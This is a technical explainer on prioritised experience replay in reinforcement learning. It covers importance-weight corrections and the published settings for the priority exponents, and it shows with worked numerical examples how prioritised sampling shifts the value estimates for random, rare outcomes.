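# Whether prioritised experience replay changes what value-learning agents optimise

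## Value learning, Bellman error and replayed experience

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent uses a numerical reward to learn which actions to take. Many agents store past experience and train on it repeatedly. With prioritised experience replay, an agent trains more often on the experiences it last predicted worst. Schaul, Quan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed this method in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) as a way to learn faster, and it roughly doubled the speed of learning on a benchmark of Atari video games. They also pointed out that uneven sampling changes the distribution of experience behind each estimate, and therefore the solution on which the estimates settle, even if the agent's behaviour stays fixed.

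They treated this as a bias to correct. The size of the bias, and whether it ever changes what the agent optimises, depend on how the agent learns values.

### Rewards, policies and values

At each step the agent observes a state s (such as a game screen), takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. The reward is a single number from a signal that the designers implemented. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in states, possibly with some randomness. An action can affect rewards many steps later, so success is usually measured by the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later.

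Environments are often random, so the same action in the same state can lead to different returns. The value function Q(s,a) is the agent's estimate of the average return after taking action a in state s. An agent with accurate values for the best policy doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can simply take the action with the highest value in each state. An error in the values therefore changes behaviour only where it changes which action has the highest value.

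True values obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. For the best possible policy it reads

Q\*(s,a) = E[ r + γ · max Q\*(s′,a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and E stands for the average over the rewards and next states that can follow s and a. In words, the value of an action equals the average of its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from then on. For a fixed policy, the same equation holds with the value of that policy's next action in place of the maximum.

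Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, turns the Bellman equation into a learning rule. After each step the agent computes a target, y = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), from the reward and its own current estimates, and moves Q(s,a) part of the way towards it. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, and the best estimate in the next state is 10. With γ = 0.9 the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, written δ, is the target minus the current estimate, here 10 − 5 = 5. With a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate moves by 0.5, to 5.5. Some papers reverse the sign of δ, but prioritising uses only its size.

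Nine of the ten points in that target came from another estimate and one from an observed reward. Using the agent's own estimates in its targets is called bootstrapping. It passes both information about distant rewards and errors in the estimates backwards, one step at a time.

In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that these updates reach the optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink so that their sum diverges but the sum of their squares stays finite. The proof also assumes a look-up table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The agent need not visit all pairs equally often or in any particular order, but the outcome of each action must be sampled from the environment's own probabilities. Prioritised replay can violate this sampling condition.

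### Storing and replaying experience

Basic Q-learning uses each step once and then discards it. In *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, Lin (1992) considered this wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as those involving damage, are harmful to obtain. He proposed experience replay, in which the agent stores its steps and presents them to the learning algorithm again as if they had just happened. He tested it on a simulated agent that had to collect food and escape four pursuers on a 25-by-25 grid.

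Lin also saw that it matters which experiences are replayed. After each game, his agents replayed a handful of sequences from the most recent hundred, with recent ones exponentially more likely to be chosen, and skipped actions that the current policy would rarely choose. He gave two reasons for care. First, replaying old, bad actions does no harm when Q-learning stores its values in a table, but in a neural network each update also disturbs the estimates for other states. Second, repeating a single experience too often can mislead the agent even about the action taken in that experience. In his example, an action brings a great penalty 80% of the time and no penalty otherwise, and an agent that trains many times on one penalty-free outcome will rate the action as harmless.

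Replay became standard with the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained to play seven Atari games from screen images in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). No table can hold an entry for every possible sequence of screens, so a neural network computes the values from the images. This is called function approximation, and it means that many states share the same parameters. The agent kept its most recent million frames of experience in a replay buffer, stored as transitions that each consist of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For each update, it drew 32 transitions uniformly at random. The buffer usually works as a queue, with new transitions overwriting the oldest (*Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling*, 2025).

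Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for replaying experience. First, the agent can use each step in several updates. Second, random draws break up the strong correlation between consecutive screens, which makes the updates less noisy. Third, an agent that trains only on its latest behaviour controls its own training data. A preference for moving left, for example, fills the data with scenes from the left-hand side, and this feedback can make learning oscillate or diverge. Averaging over older behaviour dampens the effect. Schaeffer (2022), in *Experience Replay in Machines and Mammals*, reports that removing replay from the later *Nature* version of DQN severely reduced performance on all five of the games that the developers used for prototyping.

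Because the value network computes both the estimate and the target, each update that changes the estimate also changes the target. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, describe the usual remedy, a target network. This is a frozen copy of the value network that supplies the targets for a set number of updates, after which the agent copies the current parameters into it. Between copies, the task resembles ordinary regression, with fixed inputs and fixed targets. The target network makes bootstrapping more stable, but the agent still learns from its own estimates, so any error in them enters the targets at the next copy.

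Mnih and colleagues had already noted that uniform sampling gives every transition equal importance, and suggested that a better scheme might emphasise the transitions from which the agent can learn the most. Prioritised replay does this by sampling transitions with a probability that increases with the size of their last recorded TD error.

### The error of one outcome and the average error

The TD error is computed from a single transition, so it depends on which outcome happened to occur. The Bellman error of a state-action pair is the average TD error over all the outcomes that can follow it, weighted by their true probabilities.

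Lin's risky action shows how much the TD error and the Bellman error can differ. If the penalty is 10 and the episode ends straight afterwards, there are no later rewards to count, and the true value of the action is 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8. An agent whose estimate is exactly −8 has a TD error of −10 − (−8) = −2 when the penalty arrives and 0 − (−8) = +8 when it does not. The Bellman error is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 8 = 0. The agent has nothing left to learn about this action, yet every transition that records it has a sizeable TD error, and the error for the rare outcome is four times as large in magnitude as the error for the common one.

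An agent that could compute the Bellman error would have no reason to revisit this action. Agents generally cannot compute it, because they do not know the probabilities and in a large environment may never meet the same state twice. The equations of Mnih and colleagues define the target as an average over next states, but their algorithm uses only the next state in the stored transition. Prioritised replay also uses the TD error of single transitions. In a deterministic environment the two errors are equal, so using the TD error instead makes no difference. Schaul and colleagues conceded that the TD error can be a poor guide when rewards are noisy.

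### Why the loss function matters

When the same action has several different targets, the agent must settle on one value, which depends on how the training loss penalises errors. Suppose the buffer holds five tries of the risky action in the true proportions, with targets −10, −10, −10, −10 and 0. The total loss for a few candidate values is as follows.

| Candidate value | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors |
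|---|---|---|
| −10 | 100 | 10 |
| −9 | 85 | 13 |
| −8 | 80 | 16 |
| −7 | 85 | 19 |

Squared error is lowest at −8, the mean of the targets, and absolute error is lowest at −10, the median. Fujimoto and colleagues prove both results in general. Under squared error, each target pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance, so the pulls cancel at the mean, where the errors sum to zero. Under absolute error, every target pulls equally hard, so the pulls cancel at the median, where as many targets lie above the estimate as below it.

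The value function is by definition an average return, so squared error is the loss that matches it. But DQN agents traditionally use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With the usual threshold of 1, the Huber loss over the five targets above is lowest at −9.75, much nearer to the median than to the mean. A DQN agent can therefore settle some way from the average return even when it samples experience uniformly.

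### Two ways for reweighting to act

Drawing some transitions more often than others has the same average effect as giving them more weight in the loss. The weight can have an effect in two places.

Prioritised replay can change the mix of outcomes sampled for one state-action pair. Under squared error, the estimate converges to the weighted mean of the targets, so if the agent draws the unpenalised try of the risky action twice as often as each of the others, the estimate moves from −8 to −40/6, or about −6.7. This happens even in a look-up table, because the draws no longer follow the environment's probabilities, and more training only brings the estimate closer to the wrong value.

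Prioritised replay can also change the share of training that each state-action pair receives, while leaving the mix of outcomes within each pair alone. If the values are stored in a table, this affects only the speed of learning, because the theorem of Watkins and Dayan implies that each entry still converges to its own mean. A network with too few parameters to represent every value must fit a compromise between them. For example, suppose a single parameter serves two pairs whose true values are 0 and 10. Equal shares of training put it at 5, and a three-quarters share for the second pair puts it at 7.5. Course slides from McGill University (2022) give the usual objective for approximate values as the squared value error in each state multiplied by the fraction of time the agent spends there. Changing those fractions generally changes the best compromise.

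Prioritised replay can change both the mix of outcomes replayed for a state-action pair and the share of training each pair receives, because it assigns priorities to single transitions without regard to which pair they belong to. Distinguishing the two effects still helps with diagnosis, because they occur under different conditions. When values are stored in a table, only a changed mix of outcomes can shift the final values, and only if the outcomes are random. A changed share of training can shift values even in a fully deterministic game, provided the values are approximated by a function that cannot fit them all.

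### Biased relative to what

Papers on replay often call value estimates biased without naming the standard, and at least three are in use.

One standard is the true expected return, the quantity in the Bellman equation. Even uniform replay is imperfect by this standard, because a buffer holds a finite sample. Watkins and Dayan observed that reusing stored steps biases learning towards the rewards and transitions the agent happened to experience, and that with endless reuse the agent solves the problem defined by the observed sample instead of the actual environment.

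Another standard is the result that uniform replay of the same buffer would give. The importance weights used with prioritised replay are meant to recover this result by shrinking the updates from transitions drawn too often. The full correction described in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) cancels the departure from even sampling, but it cannot repair an unrepresentative buffer. An estimate can therefore move away from the uniform-replay result and closer to the true value. Suppose that the risky action had an unlucky record, with nine penalties in ten tries. Uniform replay with squared error then settles on −9. An agent that drew the one lucky try twice as often as each of the others would settle on −90/11, about −8.2, which is biased relative to uniform replay but closer to the truth. This improvement depends on luck, but it shows that a biased estimate is not necessarily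 less accurate.

The third standard is what the agent would learn from experience generated by its current policy. A replay buffer instead contains experience from many past policies. Q-learning can in principle learn from this mixture because it is off-policy, meaning that it learns about the action it estimates to be best, whichever action the agent took. When a network estimates the values, the mixture still matters because it determines which states get most of the training. Schaul and colleagues found that uniform sampling is biased towards out-of-date transitions, typically generated by policies hundreds of thousands of updates old. Recent transitions tend to have larger errors, so prioritising tends to favour them. By this standard, prioritised replay may sometimes be less biased than uniform sampling.

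The true expected return is the most relevant standard for judging whether an agent ends up optimising something other than its reward. Most of the theory and nearly all experiments instead use uniform replay, because it is the comparison researchers can run.

By each of these standards, prioritised replay leaves the rewards unchanged. It alters only how often the agent draws a transition and how large an update it makes from it. Reward clipping, another part of the DQN recipe, does change the reward signal. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, and acknowledged that their agent could not tell large rewards from small ones as a result. Schaul and colleagues clipped rewards in both their prioritised agents and their uniform baselines, so clipping cannot by itself account for a difference between them. Any shift that prioritising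 causes must come through the fit, by changing the weight each target receives and, because targets contain the agent's own estimates, the later targets too.

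## How prioritised replay selects and reweights transitions

When rewards are rare, almost all updates in uniform replay use transitions from which the agent learns very little. Schaul and colleagues demonstrated this with the Blind Cliffwalk, a toy problem in which each state in a chain offers one right and one wrong action. A wrong action ends the episode with no reward, and the only reward is at the far end of the chain. They filled a buffer by playing out every possible sequence of actions, which for a chain of 16 states gives 131,070 transitions, only one of which contains the reward. An agent that samples uniformly draws that transition once every 131,070 samples on average, and it must then pass the value back through the other 15 states.

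The TD error helps because the agent predicts the rewarded transition badly. The simplest way to use it is to store each transition's last TD error and always replay the transition with the largest one. This greedy rule needed far fewer updates than uniform replay on the Cliffwalk, but Schaul and colleagues saw several problems with it. Random rewards keep producing large errors, as with Lin's risky action. A neural network reduces its errors slowly, so the agent keeps replaying the same few transitions and can overfit to them. A transition with a small error on its first replay may never be replayed again. Their algorithm therefore samples transitions at random, giving those with larger errors a higher probability.

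### From errors to probabilities

Each stored transition i has a priority p_i, and the agent draws it with probability

P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α,

where the sum runs over every transition in the buffer. The priority exponent α controls how strongly sampling favours high priorities. At α = 0 every term equals 1 and sampling is uniform. At α = 1 a transition with four times the priority has four times the chance of selection, and at α = 0.5 it has twice the chance.

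Schaul and colleagues tried two definitions of priority. In the proportional variant, p_i = |δ_i| + ε, where ε is a small positive constant that gives transitions with zero error some chance of selection. In the rank-based variant, the agent sorts the transitions in the buffer by the size of their last TD error and sets p_i = 1/rank(i), so the transition with the largest error has priority 1 and the next has priority 1/2.

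Suppose a buffer holds four transitions, A, B, C and D, with proportional priorities of 16, 9, 4 and 1 (ignoring ε). With α = 0.5, the agent takes square roots, which gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. These sum to 10, so the sampling probabilities are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The rank-based variant with α = 0.7 would give 41%, 25%, 19% and 15%. The two variants differ most when one error is extreme. If A's priority were 1,600, the proportional variant would draw A 87% of the time, while the rank-based probabilities would stay the same.

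Schaul and colleagues therefore expected the rank-based variant to be more robust, but the two variants performed similarly on Atari games. They suspected this was because their agents clipped both rewards and TD errors to the range from −1 to 1, which removes extreme values.

A new transition has no TD error yet, so the agent gives it the highest priority recorded so far. This makes it likely to be sampled soon, and its first replay replaces that priority with one based on its actual TD error. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) notes that this rule also biases sampling towards recent transitions.

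### One batch in numbers

Schaul and colleagues built their method into Double DQN, a version of DQN in which the current network chooses the best next action and the target network estimates that action's value. In their Atari experiments, the agent stores every transition and draws a batch of 32 after every four new ones. For each transition in the batch, it computes an importance weight and a fresh TD error, records the size of the error as the new priority, and adds the weighted update to a running total. It then uses the total to update the network once.

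The proportional variant stores priorities in a sum-tree so that the agent doesn't have to add them all up for each draw, which would be slow with a million transitions. The leaves of the tree hold the individual priorities, and every other node holds the sum of the two nodes below it. In the example, the leaves hold 4, 3, 2 and 1, the nodes above them hold 7 and 3, and the top node holds 10. To draw a transition, the agent picks a random number between 0 and 10, say 7.5. This exceeds the 7 on the left, so the agent subtracts 7 and goes right. The remaining 0.5 is less than C's 2, so it selects C. A draw follows one path down the tree, and a change of priority affects only the sums above that leaf, so either takes about 20 steps in a buffer of a million transitions. To draw a batch of k transitions, the agent divides the range from 0 to the total into k equal parts and draws once from each,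 which spreads the batch across the buffer.

The importance weight of a transition is

w_i = (N · P(i))^(−β),

and the agent then divides it by the largest weight. N is the number of transitions now in the buffer, which is smaller than its capacity until it fills up, as the blog post *Understanding Prioritized Experience Replay* points out. The product N · P(i) compares the chance of drawing the transition with its chance under uniform replay. The correction exponent β controls how much of the difference the weight undoes. The table gives the weights for the example before the division.

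| Transition | Priority | P(i) | N · P(i) | Weight at β = 0.4 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| B | 9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| C | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| D | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.44 | 2.50 |

Suppose β is 0.4 and the agent draws a batch of two, A and C. Dividing both weights by the larger gives 0.76 for A and 1 for C. The agent then computes the current TD errors. A's priority of 16 was a placeholder because A had only just entered the buffer, and its actual error is 9. C's error was 4 when the agent last replayed it, but its target has since fallen and the error is now −1. With values in a look-up table and a learning rate of 0.1, A's estimate rises by 0.1 × 0.76 × 9 = 0.68 and C's falls by 0.1. Without the weights, A's estimate would have risen by 0.9.

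A's priority is now 9 and C's is 1. B and D keep their old priorities of 9 and 1 because the agent did not replay them. The square roots for A, B, C and D are 3, 3, 1 and 1, so A and B each have a 37.5% chance of being selected in the next draw, and C and D each have a 12.5% chance.

### Priorities go out of date

The agent refreshes only the priorities of the transitions it has just replayed, because it computes their TD errors anyway. Refreshing the rest would mean running the network on the whole buffer after every update. With a million stored transitions and batches of 32, even an agent that never drew the same transition twice would need 31,250 updates to refresh every priority once. Meanwhile, the network keeps changing, and each new copy of the target network can shift many targets at once. Even a fresh priority is slightly out of date, because the agent records the error before it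 applies the update. In the example, A's recorded priority is 9, but its error after the update is about 8.3.

Out-of-date priorities do the most harm when they are too low. If the value of the next state changes, a transition that once had a small error may now have a large one. But the agent updates a transition's priority only when replaying it, and the transition may leave the buffer before that happens. Random sampling reduces the problem because every transition keeps some chance of selection. Schaul and colleagues also suggested a bonus that grows with the time since a transition's last replay.

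The agent corrects priorities that are too high sooner than those that are too low, because it soon replays the transition and updates its priority. Priorities that are too high can still cause problems when new experience arrives quickly. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) describes Ape-X, an agent in which 360 copies of the game feed about 12,500 transitions per second into one shared buffer. The learner replays about 9,700 per second, so it cannot replay every new transition even once. If all new transitions had the highest priority, the learner would concentrate on the latest data regardless of the TD errors. In Ape-X, the programs that play the games compute a TD error for each transition before sending it, so it enters the buffer with a realistic priority.

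Importance weights remain valid when priorities are stale, because each weight depends on the probability with which the agent actually drew the transition. Staleness does complicate the theory of partial correction, because the remaining bias follows the recorded TD errors rather than the current ones. Fujimoto and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that every priority matches the current TD error.

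### What the weights restore

Schaul and colleagues added the weights because prioritised sampling "changes the solution that the estimates will converge to". A short calculation shows how the weights counter this. Let u_i be the update that transition i would produce without a weight. The average update over many draws is

Σ P(i) · w_i · u_i.

At β = 1 the weight is 1/(N · P(i)), so the probabilities cancel in the expected update, leaving (1/N) · Σ u_i, the same average as under uniform replay. Transition A is sampled 1.6 times as often as under uniform replay, but each of its updates is divided by 1.6.

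The cancellation holds for every transition, so it removes both ways in which reweighting can shift values. It restores the original proportions of the outcomes recorded for each state-action pair, and each pair's original share of training. The full correction therefore works for neural networks as well as tables, when judged against uniform replay of the same buffer.

Uniform replay still samples transitions collected by a mixture of old policies. The importance-sampling weights cannot correct for this, because P(i) contains no information about which policy produced a transition.

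When β is below 1, part of the distortion remains. A transition's total influence on the average update is its probability times its weight, which is proportional to P(i)^(1−β), and therefore to the priority raised to the power α(1−β). The exponent α(1−β), which can be called the residual exponent, measures how strongly the average update is still weighted towards high-priority transitions after the correction. Fujimoto and colleagues obtain the same quantity when they rewrite prioritised replay as uniform replay with a different loss.

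With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the residual exponent is 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.36. A transition with ten times the priority of another then has 10^0.36, or about 2.3, times the influence. Without the weights, it would have about four times the influence.

Prioritising transitions can still help when importance weights fully correct for it, because the correction restores only the average update and individual updates still differ. Schaul and colleagues note that a single large step can disrupt a neural network, because the gradient (the direction in which the error falls fastest) is reliable only close to the current parameters. With prioritisation and importance weights, the agent takes many small steps on a high-error transition and recomputes the gradient each time, but the total weight on that transition is no greater than under uniform replay. Extra weight on surprising transitions is much of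 the method's intuitive appeal, but it comes only from the part of the prioritisation that the importance weights leave uncorrected, which also causes the bias.

Schaul and colleagues therefore phase in the correction, raising β linearly from a low value to 1 at the end of training. They argue that unbiased updates matter most near the end, because before then the policy, the states it visits and the bootstrapped targets are all changing anyway. They hypothesise that "a small bias can be ignored in this context", and support this with results on Atari games, including a small test of full correction throughout training.

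The argument is reasonable for the final fit, since most earlier errors will fade from estimates that have time to settle at β = 1. It is weaker for the experience in the buffer, which the agent collected by acting on its earlier, less corrected values. A linear schedule from 0.4 to 1 also leaves little time near full correction, because β stays below 0.7 for the first half of training and exceeds 0.9 only in the last sixth.

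### Dividing by the largest weight

At β = 1, a transition with a hundredth of the average chance of selection has a weight of 100, so drawing it once could destabilise the network's training. Schaul and colleagues prevent this by dividing all weights by the largest one, so that weighting can only shrink an update or leave it unchanged.

The effect of the division depends on whether the largest weight comes from the whole buffer or the current batch. Fujimoto and colleagues use the whole buffer in their analysis. Every transition then has the same divisor at any given moment, which works like a lower learning rate and leaves the balance between transitions unchanged. In practice, the divisor often comes from the current batch. *Understanding Prioritized Experience Replay* describes the method this way, and *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it in its experiments. A transition's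 weight then depends on which others the agent drew with it.

In the limiting case of a batch of one, the only weight is also the largest, so dividing it by itself always gives 1. The agent then trains with no correction, whatever the value of β.

In a batch of two, the correction is partial. With β = 1 and the original priorities, A has a weight of 0.25 when the agent draws it with D, but 1 when the agent draws A twice. D has a weight of 1 in every batch. The last row of the next table gives each transition's share of the total weight over many batches, calculated by averaging over all possible pairs and assuming independent draws.

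| Correction | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| β = 0.4, largest weight in the buffer | 34% | 29% | 22% | 15% |
| β = 1, largest weight in the buffer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| β = 1, largest weight in a batch of two | 35% | 31% | 22% | 12% |

In this example, nominally full correction with a batch of two corrects less than β = 0.4 does with a fixed divisor.

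Larger batches come closer to uniform replay. At β = 1 and with independent draws, the average weight that transition i receives is proportional to the average of min(P(i), m), where m is the smallest probability among the other members of the batch. Transitions whose probabilities are well above the usual m all receive the same total weight, as they would under uniform replay. Those with lower probabilities receive less. A batch of 32 from the four-transition buffer almost always includes D, so A, B and C each receive about 25.2% of the total weight and D receives about 24.3%.

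A real buffer can hold a million transitions, so a batch of 32 will usually miss the least likely ones. These have the smallest recorded errors, so they remain underweighted even at β = 1. This matters more when priorities vary widely. If they are all similar, the weights are close to 1 and the choice of divisor has little effect.

The division also shrinks the average update as β approaches 1, because the largest weight grows. Schaul and colleagues note this effect, which is similar to lowering the learning rate. In the example, when the divisor is the largest weight in the buffer, the average weight falls from 1 at β = 0 to 0.67 at β = 0.4 and 0.40 at β = 1. An experiment that compares values of β therefore also compares step sizes, unless the researchers adjust the learning rate to compensate.

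### Settings in published agents

Schaul and colleagues chose their exponents with a coarse search on a handful of Atari games. They used α = 0.6 with β rising from 0.4 to 1 for the proportional variant, and α = 0.7 with β rising from 0.5 to 1 for the rank-based variant. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, because high-error transitions produce larger gradients. An early rank-based agent, built on plain DQN, had no importance weights. Instead, they lowered α from 0.5 to 0 during training, so that sampling became uniform by the end.

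Later agents differ in whether they complete the correction. Rainbow, which Hessel and colleagues built by combining six improvements to DQN, completes it by raising β from 0.4 to 1, with α = 0.5. Rainbow predicts the distribution of returns instead of only the average, and its priority is the training loss, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the target distribution.

In Ape-X, Horgan and colleagues used the proportional variant's starting values, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, but kept β at 0.4, so the correction remains partial. R2D2 is a later agent that replays whole sequences of transitions and has a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) reproduces its settings, with a priority exponent of 0.9 and a β of 0.6. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) uses the same exponent and β as Ape-X, 0.6 and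 0.4. Both papers list a single value of β below 1. If β stays at that value, the argument that the bias disappears by the end of training does not apply to these agents.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still lists the same settings, α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for an agent that learns Atari games from only 100,000 steps. The agent's buffer holds 100,000 transitions, so it never discards any. Even a full correction (β = 1) would therefore restore equal weighting across all the stored transitions, including those from the agent's first random moves.

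| Agent | α | β | Residual exponent α(1−β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul and colleagues, proportional | 0.6 | 0.4 → 1 | 0.36 → 0 |
| Schaul and colleagues, rank-based | 0.7 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.35 → 0 |
| Schaul and colleagues, early DQN version | 0.5 → 0 | 0 | 0.50 → 0 |
| Rainbow | 0.5 | 0.4 → 1 | 0.30 → 0 |
| Ape-X | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| R2D2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| *Human-level Atari 200x faster* | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
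| Atari agent with 100,000 steps (2026) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

R2D2 prioritises much more strongly than Ape-X but also corrects more strongly, and their residual exponents are equal. Neither α nor β alone therefore indicates how much bias remains. The last column assumes a fixed divisor, so it understates the bias of any agent that divides by the largest weight in a small batch.

The same exponent can also produce different amounts of prioritisation, because the effect depends on how widely the priorities vary. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) combines Rainbow with IQN, another method of predicting the distribution of returns. Rainbow's exponent of 0.5 worked poorly in the combined agent because its losses varied much more than Rainbow's, and it drew some transitions so often that training became unstable. The researchers tried four lower values on five games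 and chose 0.2.

Practice varies in other recent work. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses a priority exponent of 0.99 in an agent modelled on R2D2, which makes sampling almost proportional to priority. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) lists β = 1 for prioritised replay on both MiniGrid and OGBench, but uses importance weights only on MiniGrid, so the listed β has no effect on OGBench. Some current agents don't use TD-error priorities at all. In *Physical Atari* (2026), which trains robots to play Atari games in real time, each batch of 16 contains the four newest transitions and 12 drawn uniformly from the buffer.

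## What is learned when outcomes are random

Suppose an action always ends the episode, with a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and no reward otherwise. Its true value is 0.01 × 100 = 1. An agent that keeps its values in a look-up table, trains with squared error and replays its experience uniformly will learn this value if it has enough data. If the agent uses prioritised replay instead, it can settle on a different value, however much data it has.

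### A lottery in a look-up table

Suppose the buffer holds 100 tries of the action in the true proportions, one prize and 99 blanks, and the agent's estimate starts at the correct value of 1. The TD error is 100 − 1 = 99 for the prize and 0 − 1 = −1 for each blank. With α = 1, the agent draws each transition in proportion to the absolute size of its error. The prize has a priority of 99 and the 99 blanks have a combined priority of 99, so half of all draws are the prize. The average target among the draws is therefore 50, and without importance weights the updates push the estimate above its correct value.

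As the estimate rises, the error for the prize shrinks and the errors for the blanks grow, so the agent draws more blanks. The estimate stops rising at about 9.13. At that point the error is 90.87 for the prize and −9.13 for each blank, so the agent draws the prize about ten times as often as any single blank. The prize then makes up 9.13% of the draws, so the average target is 9.13 and the expected update is zero.

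More data does not help, because a buffer containing a million lottery attempts, with the same proportions of prizes and blanks, gives the same balance. Other transitions in the buffer affect how often the agent trains on the lottery, but not how often it samples a prize relative to a blank.

The prize can be the estimated value of the next state instead of a reward. If the action led with probability 0.01 to a state whose estimated value was 100 after discounting, the targets and the result would be unchanged. The distortion can therefore also affect lotteries that take several steps.

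### Prioritised sampling as a change of loss

Fujimoto and colleagues showed how to find the fixed point without following the draws one by one. Their Theorem 1 states that a loss trained with uniform sampling has the same expected gradient as another loss trained with prioritised sampling if, for every transition, the gradient of the first loss equals the gradient of the second multiplied by the transition's priority and divided by the average priority in the buffer.

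To apply this to prioritised replay, suppose the agent trains on the loss |δ|^τ / τ. Squared error corresponds to τ = 2 (with the usual factor of one half) and absolute error to τ = 1. The unweighted gradient of a transition has size |δ|^(τ−1). Its sampling probability and importance weight together multiply this by a factor proportional to |δ|^(α − αβ), the error raised to the residual exponent. The product is |δ|^(τ − 1 + α − αβ). This is the size of the gradient of the loss

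|δ|^(τ + α − αβ) / (τ + α − αβ),

so prioritised replay with the original loss has the same expected gradient as uniform replay with this one, up to a constant. That is Theorem 3 of Fujimoto and colleagues. The constant is N · min|δ|^(αβ) / Σ|δ|^α, where the minimum and the sum run over the whole buffer. It changes as the errors change, but at any moment it is the same for every transition, so it acts like a learning rate and does not move the fixed point.

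With squared error, the power is 2 plus the residual exponent, or 2 + α(1 − β). The fixed point is the mean of the targets in general only when the power is exactly 2, so prioritised replay with squared error is unbiased only if the agent does not prioritise (α = 0) or corrects fully (β = 1).

Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, independently proved a special case for ordinary regression, where a model f predicts a fixed target y for each input. If training examples are sampled in proportion to |f − y|, the expected gradient of the squared error (f − y)² / 2 equals the expected gradient of the cubic loss |f − y|³ / 3 under uniform sampling, divided by the average absolute error. The general formula also gives a power of 3 when τ = 2, α = 1 and β = 0.

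A higher power gives extreme targets more influence. The minimum is at the median for a power of 1 and at the mean for a power of 2. As the power grows without limit, the minimum approaches the midpoint between the lowest and highest targets, which is 50 for the lottery. Since α is normally at most 1, prioritised replay with squared error corresponds to a power between 2 and 3.

### The size of the shift

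Write k for the residual exponent α(1 − β). If Q is the estimate, the lottery's two outcomes balance when

0.01 · (100 − Q)^(1+k) = 0.99 · Q^(1+k).

Dividing and taking the root gives (100 − Q)/Q = 99^(1/(1+k)), and therefore

Q = 100 / (1 + 99^(1/(1+k))).

As Q rises, the left side of the balance equation falls and the right side rises, so the equation has only one solution, and the average update moves the estimate towards it from either side. At k = 0 the solution is 1. With the common setting α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, k is 0.36 and the estimate settles at 3.30. Without importance weights, it settles at 5.36 for α = 0.6 and at 9.13 for α = 1.

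If the agent has a second action that always pays 3, it learns that action's value exactly under any of these settings, because the outcome never varies and the error can fall to zero. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, it values the lottery at 3.30, so it wrongly prefers the lottery to the sure 3 and gives up 2 points on average each time it makes this choice.

The reversal ends once β exceeds about 0.46. If β rises linearly from 0.4 to 1 and the value estimates adjust as quickly as β changes, this happens about a tenth of the way through training. The reversal lasts longer when the options are closer in value. When the alternative is a sure reward of 1.5, the agent prefers the lottery until β reaches about 0.84, 73% of the way through training. An agent that holds β at 0.4 keeps preferring the lottery in both cases.

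The next table gives the fixed points for different chances of winning 100, again with squared error.

| Chance of 100 | True value | α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | α = 0.6, β = 0 | α = 1, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.32 | 3.07 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.30 | 5.36 | 9.13 |
| 10% | 10 | 16.6 | 20.2 | 25.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 |

The relative overestimate is largest for the rarest prizes. At the common setting, the agent overrates a one-in-ten chance by a factor of 1.7, a one-in-a-hundred chance by 3.3 and a one-in-a-thousand chance by 6.2. The size of the prize does not affect these factors, because multiplying every outcome by ten also multiplies the fixed point by ten.

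### Rare losses, common losses and even gambles

If the action instead gives a reward of −100 with probability 0.01, the results are the same with the signs reversed. The true value is −1, and at the common setting the estimate settles at −3.30. The agent would accept a guaranteed loss of 3 to avoid an average loss of 1. Prioritised replay therefore exaggerates rare outcomes, whether they are good or bad.

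As a result, two actions with the same average return can end up with very different value estimates. For example, the lottery has a true value of 1, and so does an action that gives a reward of 2 on 99% of tries and −98 on the rest. This second action is the rare loss with 2 added to every outcome. Adding a constant shifts the fixed point by that constant, so the action's estimate settles at 2 − 3.30 = −1.30. The agent therefore strongly prefers the lottery when it should be indifferent between the two.

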